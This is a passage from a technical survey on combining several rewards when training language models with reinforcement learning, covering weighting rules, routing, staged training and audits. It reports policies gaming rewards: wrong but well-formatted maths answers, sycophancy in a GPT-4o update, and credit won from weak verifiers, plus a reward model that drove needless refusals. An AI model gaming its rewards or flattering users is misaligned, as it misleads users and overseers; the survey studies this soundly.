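Averaging first makes sense when the results add up over many uses, as *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) notes in discussing that survey. For example, a short response tomorrow can offset the cost of running a model for a long one today. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) uses medical treatment as the opposite case, because patients care about their own balance of cure and side effects, not the average over all patients. The same applies to the medical summary. GRPO scores each response before any averaging, so a nonlinear rule in the reward applies to each summary separately. A weighted sum gives the same result in either order, so it can't rank a compromise above a mixture with better averages.

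Mixing also complicates Lu and colleagues' argument that random sampling makes a language model's tradeoffs so irregular that no fixed weights can find the best ones. Sampling also makes mixtures possible, and if a policy could give any response any probability, mixtures would fill every dent in the front of average scores. A real network has less freedom, so we have to measure how much fixed weights lose on average scores. Their loss on individual responses doesn't depend on the result.

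### The dispute over scalar reward

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximizing reward could account for intelligence and its associated abilities. They meant a scalar reward, a single number, which they wrote can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that an agent should receive a list of rewards instead, for three reasons that bear on reward design.

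One objection to using a single score is that a linear weighting can't favor solutions where the Pareto front curves inward. This limitation applies to weighted sums but not to all scalar scores. Taking the minimum of the criterion scores also gives a single number, and it selects the middling summary.

A lexicographic ordering gives one criterion absolute priority and uses the next only to break ties. No single number can represent such an ordering when both criteria vary continuously. When the first criterion is a yes or no, a single number is enough to rank individual summaries. For example, if warmth is scored between 0 and 1, the reward 2 × correct + warmth gives every correct summary at least 2 and every wrong one at most 1. But the ranking doesn't carry over to policies, which training compares by their average reward. A policy that gets 1% of doses wrong and always scores 1 for warmth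 averages 2.98, while one that never gets a dose wrong and scores 0.5 for warmth averages 2.5. Training on this reward would favor the policy that makes mistakes.

Their third reason, the most useful in practice, is that an agent can adjust quickly when its goals change if it has learned about each reward, but has no basis for adapting if it has seen only a total. If a hospital decides that brevity should matter more, a developer with separate scores can recompute the totals for old responses without having anyone rate them again, though the policy would usually still need more training.

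Vamplew and colleagues also argue that scalar rewards make unsafe behavior by a powerful agent more likely, but that claim goes further than these examples can support. For a method like GRPO, which needs one number per response, their arguments are reasons to keep the separate scores and choose the combining rule carefully, but they don't show that using a single final number is a mistake.

### When the total rises and accuracy falls

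Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, show how badly chosen weights can affect training. They trained models on mathematics problems with separate rewards for a correct answer, the required format and a suitable length. Equal weights again gave the same total to a response that was only correct and one that was only well formatted.

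Between steps 35 and 40 of training with fixed equal weights, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The rest of the total, which comes from format and length, rose by 0.696, while accuracy fell by only 0.168. Accuracy would have needed more than four times the weight of each of the others for the total to fall.

Short, well-formatted wrong answers became so common that few groups contained a correct answer to learn from, even though no individual reward was faulty. Yuan and colleagues also tried a fixed weighting that counted accuracy twice as much as each of the other rewards. The resulting model was more accurate than the one trained with equal weights, but still did worse than the model before training.

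Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights as training proceeds. With K criteria, the weight on criterion i is

w_i = K × U_i / Σ_j U_j, where U_i = S_i × V_i × P_i.

S_i is large when the criterion's average score is below the average over all criteria. V_i is 1 plus the ratio of the score's standard deviation to its mean, so it is large when the score varies a lot. P_i is large when the score has stopped improving or is falling. Suppose accuracy averages 0.2, format and length each average 0.9, all three are yes-or-no scores, and none has changed recently. Under the default settings, accuracy gets a weight of about 2.73 and the others about 0.14 each. One point of accuracy then counts as much as about 20 points of format, a ratio that no developer chose directly.

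The table shows percentages for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks. DRBO is an earlier adaptive method, and the table shows its version that gives more weight to criteria that have recently improved.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
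| Accuracy counted double | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| DRBO | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Compared with equal weights, AMRP raises accuracy from 37.5 to 60.7 but lowers the three-criterion average from 75.4 to 66.8, the lowest of the four training methods. Training with equal weights made the model worse at mathematics, even though it raised the average by 29 points. Accuracy should also be compared with the starting model's, because AMRP scores 23 points higher than equal weights but only 5 points higher than the starting model.

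AMRP's format score is lower partly because the model reasons for longer on hard problems and may reach the 3,000-token limit before it writes the closing tags, which lowers its length score too. Even so, if another program has to read every answer, a model that follows the format 70% of the time may be useless however well it reasons.

Not every set of rewards involves such a tradeoff. When Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions with citations, AMRP scored 65.7 on correctness and 85.4 on citation quality, compared with 37.4 and 81.0 for equal weights. In a test with three of ArmoRM's ratings, which tend to rise together, AMRP raised the average by only about half a point.

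AMRP gives more weight to scores that are low or unstable, whether the criterion is hard to meet or the judge is unreliable, so an inconsistent judge of warmth could count for more because it is inconsistent. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't check the rewards themselves. Their main comparison includes neither a gate nor a run trained on accuracy alone, so it doesn't show that adaptive weights are the best way to protect accuracy.

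### Whose taste the weights reflect

A developer can measure whether a weighting harms accuracy but can't determine by measurement how much warmth is worth, and different groups of readers can want opposite things. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared passages written by people with passages written by prompted AI models. On writing quality, the trained readers' odds of choosing the AI text were 0.13 times their odds of choosing the human text, while the general readers' odds were 1.82 times. A reward trained on one group's choices would push a policy away from what the other group likes.

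*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found a similar divide. It fitted a separate set of weights on textual features to each reader's preferences, then sorted the readers into two clusters by those weights. Most general readers fell into one cluster and most critics and experts into the other. The weights therefore depend on who the raters are.

Readers also differ within a group. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each choose the passage they preferred in 100 pairs of short literary passages. Three people judged each pair, and their agreement was low, with an average Fleiss's kappa of 0.14. A model trained on one reader's choices predicted that reader's other choices with 75.8% accuracy, while a model trained on majority votes predicted other majority votes with 67.7% accuracy.

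The gap between those figures is less reliable than it looks, because Chung and colleagues tested each model after each of ten passes through the data and reported the best result. A personal model's test set had at most ten pairs, and the best of ten independent rounds of guessing on ten pairs would average 74%. On the roughly 200 pairs in each pooled test set, it would average about 55%. Successive passes aren't independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still favors the personal models. Logistic regression, a simpler method without this selection, reached about 62% for individual readers. The low kappa is better evidence that tastes differ, because it doesn't depend on any of these models.

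What people say they value can be hard to turn into reward weights. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu reanalyzed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people from many countries first said how much seven qualities of AI responses mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses. They measured each quality from the text, for example by counting numbers and capitalized words to measure factuality. People who gave a quality higher priority did not reliably give more weight to its text measure in their ratings.

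The result changed when the researchers scored each model on each quality by averaging other participants' judgments of its responses. People who cared more about a quality gave relatively higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it. This link disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality, so it didn't just reflect a general liking for good models. A developer who asks people about "factuality" and then rewards capitalized words may be measuring something those people didn't mean.

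Concrete requests were more useful than priorities among the seven qualities for setting a specific weight. Of all the features, response length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey hadn't asked about it. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight, but their priorities among the seven qualities did not predict that weight. To set a length reward, it is therefore probably better to ask people whether they would like shorter answers than to ask how important helpfulness is.

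Personal information barely helped to predict which responses people would rate higher. A model that ignored individual differences ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly, and the most useful personal information added 0.13 percentage points. A better model without personal information added 1.11 points. People still differed considerably in how much they rewarded length, but the median person had only six conversations. In simulations with differences of that size, estimates of a person's weights from two halves of their conversations were almost uncorrelated, so six conversations were too few to estimate those weights reliably.

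### What personalization and shared standards reward

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested personalization with its intended users. They brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later to talk to four models without knowing which was which. Participants chose the opening response from a model trained on everyone's preferences together with their own personal settings as best 31.8% of the time, compared with 28.5% for a model trained only on the pooled preferences, 22.0% for the starting model, and 17.7% for a model prompted with a description of the user. After full conversations, they rated the model with personal settings only 1.46 points above the pooled one on a 100-point scale.

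Changing tastes probably don't explain the small difference, since 92% of participants agreed that what they had written two years earlier still described their preferences. Preference training also strengthened habits that people reward in the moment, making both models write longer responses, flatter and agree with users more, and act more like a friend. Each additional 100 characters in an opening response was associated with 1.57 times the odds of it being chosen. Personal weights can therefore reproduce the biases of an overall score.

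Simulated users are a poor substitute for asking people. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, its overall ranking of the four models was similar to theirs. But even after reading a participant's conversations, it identified that person's favorite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time. A simulated panel might give a reasonable average but misrepresent how people disagree.

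The opposite approach is to train every model toward one standard of good taste. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that doing this to image models narrows artistic expression. They had a language model rewrite 300 captions to ask for qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting or a gloomy mood. They then used reward models to score two images against each rewritten caption, one made from that caption and one from the original, and checked which scored higher.

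HPSv3, a reward model trained on human preferences, scored the image that fit the request higher in only 38.1% of cases. BLIP, which matches images to text and has no preference training, did so in 96.5% of cases, so the request was not too hard to understand. The problem varies between reward models, since another, PickScore, reached 85.1%. In a separate test, when the prompt specified anger, HPSv3 favored an angry face over a happy one only 19% of the time.

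How HPSv3's developers chose its data may have contributed. According to Guo and colleagues, annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time to qualify, and the developers trained only on pairs where the annotators' agreement exceeded a 95% confidence threshold. Like HelpSteer2's filter, these rules could remove pairs on which people's tastes differ.

Guo and colleagues accept that a product's default can follow what most people like, but argue that general preferences shouldn't override an explicit request. They point to commercial models that produce both conventional and deliberately ugly images well. People are also much more likely to agree on whether an image is as dark as the user asked than on whether it is beautiful. HPSv3 combines the two judgments in one score, weighted so that beauty can outweigh following the request. Scoring them separately would let a developer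 require the image to follow the request before its beauty counts. Similarly, a reward for warmth shouldn't override a patient's request for "just the facts".

### How to report the results

An average score can hide a fall in accuracy, and results at a single weighting don't show the effect of changing the weights. Lu and colleagues report results for each criterion at three weightings. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B, trained on mathematics problems with GRPO and fixed weights. Each figure is an average over the run's Pareto front rather than the result of one final model.

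| Weights (accuracy, brevity, clarity) | Accuracy | Mean tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.832 | 701 | 0.962 |
| Roughly equal | 0.832 | 687 | 0.935 |
| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.837 | 650 | 0.970 |

Halving the weight on accuracy did not reduce accuracy, so this setup had little visible tradeoff over that range. In fine-grained RLHF, by contrast, changing the relevance weight changed the length and content of the answers. A single run would not reveal which case applied.

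Reports should also include repeated runs. Lu and colleagues' adaptive method multiplies the rewards by a larger factor when training reaches a new part of the Pareto front. With GRPO and the accuracy-heavy weights, it beat fixed weights on all three measures, but results with the other two sets of weights were mixed. GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation would cancel that factor, so some of these differences may be chance variation between runs.

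Evenly spaced weights don't necessarily produce evenly spaced results. In the example with three summaries, eleven weights from 0 to 1 would select only the two extremes. *SURF* (2026) proposes a way to adjust the weights so the results cover the front more evenly. A developer without such a method can run a few weightings and add more where the results change sharply.

For the medical summary, a report could look like the following table, with invented numbers. The last two columns give the shares of patients and nurses who found the trained model's summary warmer than the starting model's, excluding ties.

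| Brevity weight : warmth weight | Right dose | Within 150 words | Both | Warmer, patients | Warmer, nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 91% | 62% | 55% | – | – |
| 3 : 1 | 95% | 96% | 92% | 48% | 55% |
| 1 : 1 | 95% | 90% | 86% | 61% | 52% |
| 1 : 3 | 94% | 71% | 66% | 74% | 38% |

The "both" column shows how often the same summary meets both criteria, which the separate averages can't show. If half of all summaries have the right dose and half keep to the limit, anywhere from none to half of them may do both.

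Reporting each group's votes separately is just as important. With equal numbers of patients and nurses, pooling their votes would give about 56% for both the 1 : 1 and the 1 : 3 weightings, although most nurses no longer found the summaries warmer at 1 : 3. The report should also state how many raters were in each group, how often they declared a tie, how much they agreed with one another, the scale of each score, and who chose the weights. Publishing the individual votes would let a hospital with different patients work out its own balance.

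## Dividing rewards by task or training stage

A developer can avoid weighing correctness against warmth by never scoring the same response on both. Routing does this by choosing a reward to suit each prompt. For example, a program checks the answer to an arithmetic question, while a reward model trained on preferences scores a condolence letter. Staged training uses the rewards at different times, usually checkable rewards first and preference rewards later.

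Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that a deterministic check is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so developers can train against it for longer. Both methods separate the two rewards so that a developer can train extensively against the check and more cautiously against the reward model.

### The prompt mix as a hidden weight

Routing fits GRPO well because GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so it never compares a letter's score for charm with a sum's score for correctness. Dividing by the standard deviation within each group puts both kinds of score on one scale, so developers don't have to decide how many points of one are worth a point of the other.

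But the mix of prompts now determines how much each kind of reward influences training, as the weights did before. Suppose each training batch has 24 arithmetic prompts and 8 writing prompts. If rewards vary within every group, writing supplies a quarter of the training signal. Later, the policy gets every attempt right on half of the arithmetic prompts, so those groups have advantages of zero. The writing groups still have non-zero advantages, because a reward model's scores almost never tie. They now make up 8 of the 20 groups that contribute to training, or 40%, so the influence of taste has grown without anyone changing a setting. A developer can catch this by logging how many groups of each kind have non-zero advantages.

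Routing also can't stop training on one group from affecting the others, because every group updates the same network. For example, what the policy learns from writing condolence letters can change how it does arithmetic.

### Checks first, preferences late

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used both routing and stages to train its reasoning model R1. An earlier model, R1-Zero, learned only from rule-based rewards, which gave equal weight to a correct answer and the required format. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and it did poorly at writing and open questions. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of reasoning tasks because it had found them easy to hack in large-scale training.

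R1 itself went through four stages:

1. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, plus a reward for the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language.
3. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, of which roughly a quarter covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions.
4. Another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, with general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400.

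In the last stage, mathematics, coding and logic prompts kept their rule-based rewards. General prompts were divided into a helpfulness set and a safety set, each with its own reward model. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek model had judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to interfere less with the reasoning, while the safety model scored both the reasoning and the answer.

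DeepSeek kept the preference phase short because longer training could lead to reward hacking. In one run, optimizing the helpfulness reward kept raising that reward but lowered performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site. The helpfulness model had been trained only on non-reasoning prompts.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, suggests another reason for the order, which is that rule-based rewards let fragile reasoning skills develop safely, and preference rewards become feasible only once those skills are solid. This is plausible, but the results below can't test it because they cover only one order. IFEval measures whether a model follows format instructions. In AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, a GPT-4 model judges open-ended answers.

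| After stage | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First fine-tuning | 59.0 | 1534 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| 2. Rule-based rewards | 74.0 | 1687 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| 3. Second fine-tuning | 78.1 | 1746 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| 4. Mixed rewards | 79.8 | 2029 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

The rule-based stage raised AIME by 15 points but lowered ArenaHard by almost 4. The final stage raised AlpacaEval by 25.5 points and ArenaHard by 16.7 without hurting performance in mathematics or programming, which supports a short, late preference phase. But the final stage also included 1,300 steps without preference rewards, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the last 400 steps, which used them. DeepSeek also used ArenaHard's prompt format to judge the helpfulness pairs, so part of the gain on that benchmark may come from training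 toward its style of judging.

Even this design adds rewards together within a response, since DeepSeek added the language reward to the others for both reasoning and general prompts. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the language reward kept the reasoning in one language and left mathematics performance about the same, but slightly reduced coding performance. DeepSeek accepted this drop because people prefer reasoning they can read.

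A limit on training steps also restrains useful learning about taste as much as it restrains the effects of flaws in the reward model. To choose the limit, a developer needs some other measure of the damage those flaws cause. DeepSeek could use scores on Codeforces, where programs can be tested, but those scores might not have changed if the helpfulness model had rewarded flattery instead.

### A model that judges its own writing

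For Kimi K2 (2025), the Chinese lab Moonshot used checkable rewards for mathematics, logic and coding. For subjective tasks such as creative writing, K2 judged its own responses by comparing them in pairs, using three sets of rubrics. The core rubrics covered clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity. Human annotators wrote a second set for particular kinds of instruction. Under the third set, meant to prevent reward hacking, responses could not open with praise for the user or the question, or explain why they were good.

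As the critic, K2 could weigh the rubrics against its own judgment, except for any that Moonshot made mandatory. So although the criteria were listed separately, K2 combined them by an unstated rule, as in Gunjal and colleagues' implicit aggregation.

A model that grades itself may miss its own faults, so Moonshot kept training the critic on K2's responses to prompts with checkable answers. This could correct a critic that prefers a persuasive wrong proof. It is less clear that it improves judgments of style, because the WritingPreferenceBench results suggest that skill at judging correctness doesn't necessarily carry over.

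Moonshot acknowledged that the rubrics could favor confident answers even when the question was uncertain, because they discouraged disclaimers and rewarded a single clear recommendation. A critic using these rubrics might mark down a medical summary for a caveat that the trial was too small to settle the question.

Like DeepSeek, Moonshot combined routing with other methods. For prompts with detailed instructions, it used programs to check requirements such as length and a language model to judge the less clear-cut ones. It also checked for responses that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. Each type of task had a token limit, and responses that exceeded it were penalized. K2's training algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so how much a reward's prompts count depends on the range of the reward as well as the number of prompts.

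### Prompts that need both

Routing works worst on prompts like the medical summary. If the prompt goes to the dose check, nothing rewards a kind tone, although the policy may still use one it learned from other prompts. If it goes to a preference model, a wrong dose lowers the reward only to the extent that the model detects it. R1's general prompts had a similar problem. Each prompt received either a helpfulness reward or a safety reward, but an answer to a question about mixing medicines should be both helpful and safe.

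The developer could send the prompt to the dose check half the time and to a warmth judge the other half. On average, each response would then get half its advantage for the dose plus half its advantage for warmth. GDPO computes the same sum, apart from a constant factor, before its final normalization. Alternating between rewards therefore amounts to adding them and has the same risks. It also rules out a gate, which needs both scores for the same response.

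*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI method that routes prompts but still combines rewards within each response. The method deals with requests involving subjects such as crime or self-harm, where the model must decide correctly whether to help and also use the right tone.

The method first sorts prompts by the response they call for: full help, a brief refusal, or a gentler refusal that acknowledges the user's distress. This determines which rules apply. A language model then estimates the probability that each of a list of propositions is true, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". The reward is

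total = helpfulness score + Σ w_i φ_i,

where the helpfulness score comes from an ordinary reward model trained without unsafe requests. Each φ_i is the probability of one proposition or of a combination of them, and w_i is its weight. Each type of response uses about 20 of these features.

OpenAI fitted the weights instead of choosing them by hand. It generated responses of known quality, such as an ideal refusal, a scolding one and one with forbidden content, and minimized

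max(0, 1 + total for the worse response − total for the better one)

over pairs of them. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a scolding refusal 1.2 and a polite one 0.9, and the grader puts the probability of judgmental language at 0.9 and 0.05. With a weight of −1 on that proposition, the totals are 0.3 and 0.85. The polite refusal leads by 0.55, and the loss is 0.45. With a weight of −2, the totals are −0.6 and 0.8, the lead exceeds 1, and the loss is zero.

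People on the research team then labeled responses without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety preferences | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules added to helpfulness | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it treats them as equally important. The model trained with the rules has the best F1, but a developer who cares most about preventing unsafe responses might still choose the model trained on human preferences. The difference in safety was clearer on unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Using the rules' own grader, 4.0% of responses were unsafe with the rules and 0.2% with human preferences. Using Llama Guard, a separate classifier, the figures were 4.8%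 and 1.2%.

The human-preference model in these comparisons was a second attempt, made after the first refused every safe request in the test set. Only a third of the training examples for safe requests included a refusal marked as bad, so the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The written instructions were clear about when to comply, but the preference data didn't capture all of that information. Using rules to grade each new response directly avoids having to convert the instructions into preference data.

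Mu and colleagues also tried something closer to pure routing, in which only the rules scored safety prompts and the helpfulness model scored the rest. Needless refusals rose slightly, which is weak evidence for combining the two scores on prompts that need both. Changing the ratio of prompts that called for refusal to prompts that called for help shifted the balance between safety and needless refusals, as one would expect if the prompt mix acts as a weight.

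The rules worked because good refusals have features that are easy to state and recognize. Mu and colleagues expect rules to be harder to apply to tasks like essay writing. For these, they suggest using rules for clear requirements, such as avoiding slang, and human preferences for qualities such as coherence. The graders also have to be capable, since the largest model judged propositions correctly 93.6% of the time and the smallest only 43.8%.

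### The GPT-4o rollback

Adding a preference signal can also upset a mix of rewards that had been working. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update four days later because the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training on several reward signals at once, for criteria such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, but it doesn't give the signals' weights.

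The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier that week, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

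Changes that pass separately can fail together. In an invented example, a user describes a reckless business plan, and the primary reward scores a candid reply 0.3 higher than an agreeable one. A new signal with a weight of 0.4 scores the agreeable reply 0.5 higher, which cuts the candid reply's lead by 0.2. The candid reply still wins by 0.1, so the new signal passes. A second signal with the same scores and weight would also pass if tested alone, but with both in place the agreeable reply wins by 0.1. The real interaction was more complicated because it also involved memory and fresher data, which aren't reward signals.

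OpenAI's offline tests looked good because they measured qualities such as mathematics, coding and general usefulness, and none of the tests it used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. A small trial with users also went well, but its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it probably shared the new reward's bias. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called that decision wrong. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

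The reward signals were already separate in this case. That didn't help, because no signal or release test isolated the quality that got worse.

### Practice in 2026

Developers' more recent reports describe quite different arrangements. The simplest is to use reinforcement learning only for what a program can check. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the programming-tools company JetBrains, explains that every training prompt has an unambiguous check, so training doesn't need a reward model whose noise could overwhelm the signal. Anything the model learns about tone then has to come mainly from earlier training stages.

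Other developers mix the two kinds of reward more freely. Plesner and colleagues write that the field has expanded from verifiable rewards to rubrics that cover preferences and style as well as correctness. They cite 2026 reports from Microsoft AI and Xiaomi when discussing rewards for style, consistency and length. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Omni Thinker, which combines rule-based rewards with rubric-guided preferences for dialogue and writing. The survey also covers methods that switch to repeated comparisons when rubric scores can't reliably separate responses to the same prompt.

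DeepSeek has taken routing further. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trains a separate expert model for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each expert goes through fine-tuning and then GRPO, with reward models suited to its domain. A single student model then learns from all the experts through on-policy distillation: the student writes responses, and training brings its probabilities closer to a teacher's by reducing

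average of [log π_student(y | x) − log π_teacher(y | x)],

where y is a response that the student wrote to prompt x. This quantity is the reverse KL divergence. Since the experts train separately, the coding reward and the instruction-following reward never have to share an update during reinforcement learning.

The same difficulty arises when a prompt needs two teachers. Suppose a developer had one teacher expert in medical accuracy and another expert in style, and trained the student toward both with equal weight. The student's best probabilities would be proportional to the square root of the product of the teachers' probabilities.

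| Summary | Accuracy teacher | Style teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right dose, plain | 70% | 5% | 30% |
| Right dose, warm | 29% | 45% | 58% |
| Wrong dose, warm | 1% | 50% | 11% |

The student favors the summary to which both teachers assign a reasonably high probability, which is what the developer wants. But it gets the dose wrong 11% of the time, compared with 1% for the accuracy teacher. Raising the accuracy teacher's weight to 0.8 and lowering the other's to 0.2 would cut wrong doses to 3%, but it would also cut warm, correct summaries from 58% to 42%.

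## Testing whether the reward is being gamed

A training score can't show whether a policy has improved, because training pushes the policy toward whatever raises that score. The developer needs other measurements throughout training, since gaming often follows a period of real progress. Before training starts, the developer sets aside a few hundred prompts. The starting model answers all of them, as does each checkpoint (a saved version of the policy).

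Two faults can make a rising score misleading. The verifier may misapply the rubric, for example by crediting a summary with a warning that it doesn't contain. Or the rubric itself may leave out something important, such as whether the rest of the summary is true. A better verifier fixes only the first fault, so an audit has to test for both.

| Step | What the developer does | What it can reveal |
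|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plots the score for each criterion | Gains on some criteria that hide losses on others |
| 2 | Regrades responses with judges not used in training | Errors in applying the rubric |
| 3 | Has judges compare responses without the rubric | Gaps in the rubric |
| 4 | Counts words and false claims | Padding, and errors that no criterion covers |
| 5 | Chooses a checkpoint using steps 2 to 4 | Training that has gone on too long |

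### Plotting each criterion

The total reward can rise because the easy criteria improve while the hard ones do not. In Rao and Callison-Burch's run, for example, style improved more than content. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports a more extreme case in translation, where GRPO had separate rewards for readability and consistency, but the policy gamed the readability reward and did not optimize for consistency.

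According to the paper, this happens because the reward that varies more within a group has more influence on the total. A developer should therefore log each criterion's standard deviation within groups as well as its average.

These plots still depend on the training verifier. If the line for "states the main warning" goes up, either more summaries state the warning or the policy has learned wording that the verifier wrongly accepts.

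### Regrading with other judges

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a routine developers can copy. Every 20 training steps, the researchers grade responses to unfamiliar kinds of prompts with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. They track the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two scores, and the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge marks as unmet. They also track the full reward on familiar prompts, because a remedy can appear to reduce gaming when it has only slowed training.

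Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI carried out a much fuller audit in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. In each subject, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and the other a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as a reference panel and never supplied training rewards. On the starting model's responses, GPT-4o-mini's judgments matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B's matched on 92% in both subjects.

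Their main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only what the policy has just learned to get credit for:

exploitation rate = Σ w · N · J / Σ w · N.

The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt, and w is the criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training verifier credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. J is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion now. If the verifier newly credits criteria worth 10 points and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 4 of those points, the rate is 40%.

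| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-verifier medical run, about two-thirds of the new credit was for things the panel agreed the responses hadn't done. Policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points, so the problem isn't confined to the smallest model. But Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

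The exploitation rate can also rise because real progress slows. Suppose a policy gains 60 deserved credits and 40 undeserved ones in an early window, then 20 deserved and 40 undeserved in a later one. The rate rises from 40% to 67%, although the policy is gaming the verifier no faster than before. Plotting the number of undeserved credits alongside the rate would show this. In the Scale AI runs, the number of undeserved credits grew too.

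The figures for the stronger verifier are harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and failures. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 in both subjects, the same as the panel members and their unanimous verdicts, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 and 75. They call their exploitation rates lower bounds, but when GPT-OSS-120B and the panel disagree, the panel may be wrong, so some of the 15% to 28% could be deserved credit. Panel errors are much less likely to explain a rate that climbs from 39% to 65% during one run.

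### Three kinds of verifier error

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model explain each of 53,447 cases of undeserved credit and sorted the explanations into three groups. The examples here come from the medical summary.

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the summary contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Gives the dose and says to take it with food | Only the dose |
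| Treats unstated content as stated | 34.6% | Explains what to do about a missed dose | "Take one tablet every day" |
| Accepts something related but different | 29.4% | Warns about bleeding | "Side effects are possible" |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The proportions barely changed during training.

The grading instructions already told the verifier to reject a criterion if any part was missing, so a firmer instruction may not help much. Splitting a criterion such as "gives the dose and says to take it with food" into two looks more promising, since accepting one of two required elements as enough accounted for 32.9% of errors.

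A developer can use the content-deletion test from *MetaRubric* (2026) to check whether a verifier gives credit for content that a response doesn't state. The developer deletes the passage that should have earned the credit and grades the response again. If a summary still gets credit for its advice on missed doses after that advice is deleted, the credit did not depend on it.

One undeserved credit can reverse what the policy learns. Suppose three summaries in a group of four score 0.5 and the fourth scores 0.6, including 0.2 for advice it never gave. The fourth is above the group mean of 0.525, so GRPO makes it more likely. Without the undeserved 0.2, it would score 0.4 against a mean of 0.475, and GRPO would make it less likely.

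### Comparing responses without the rubric

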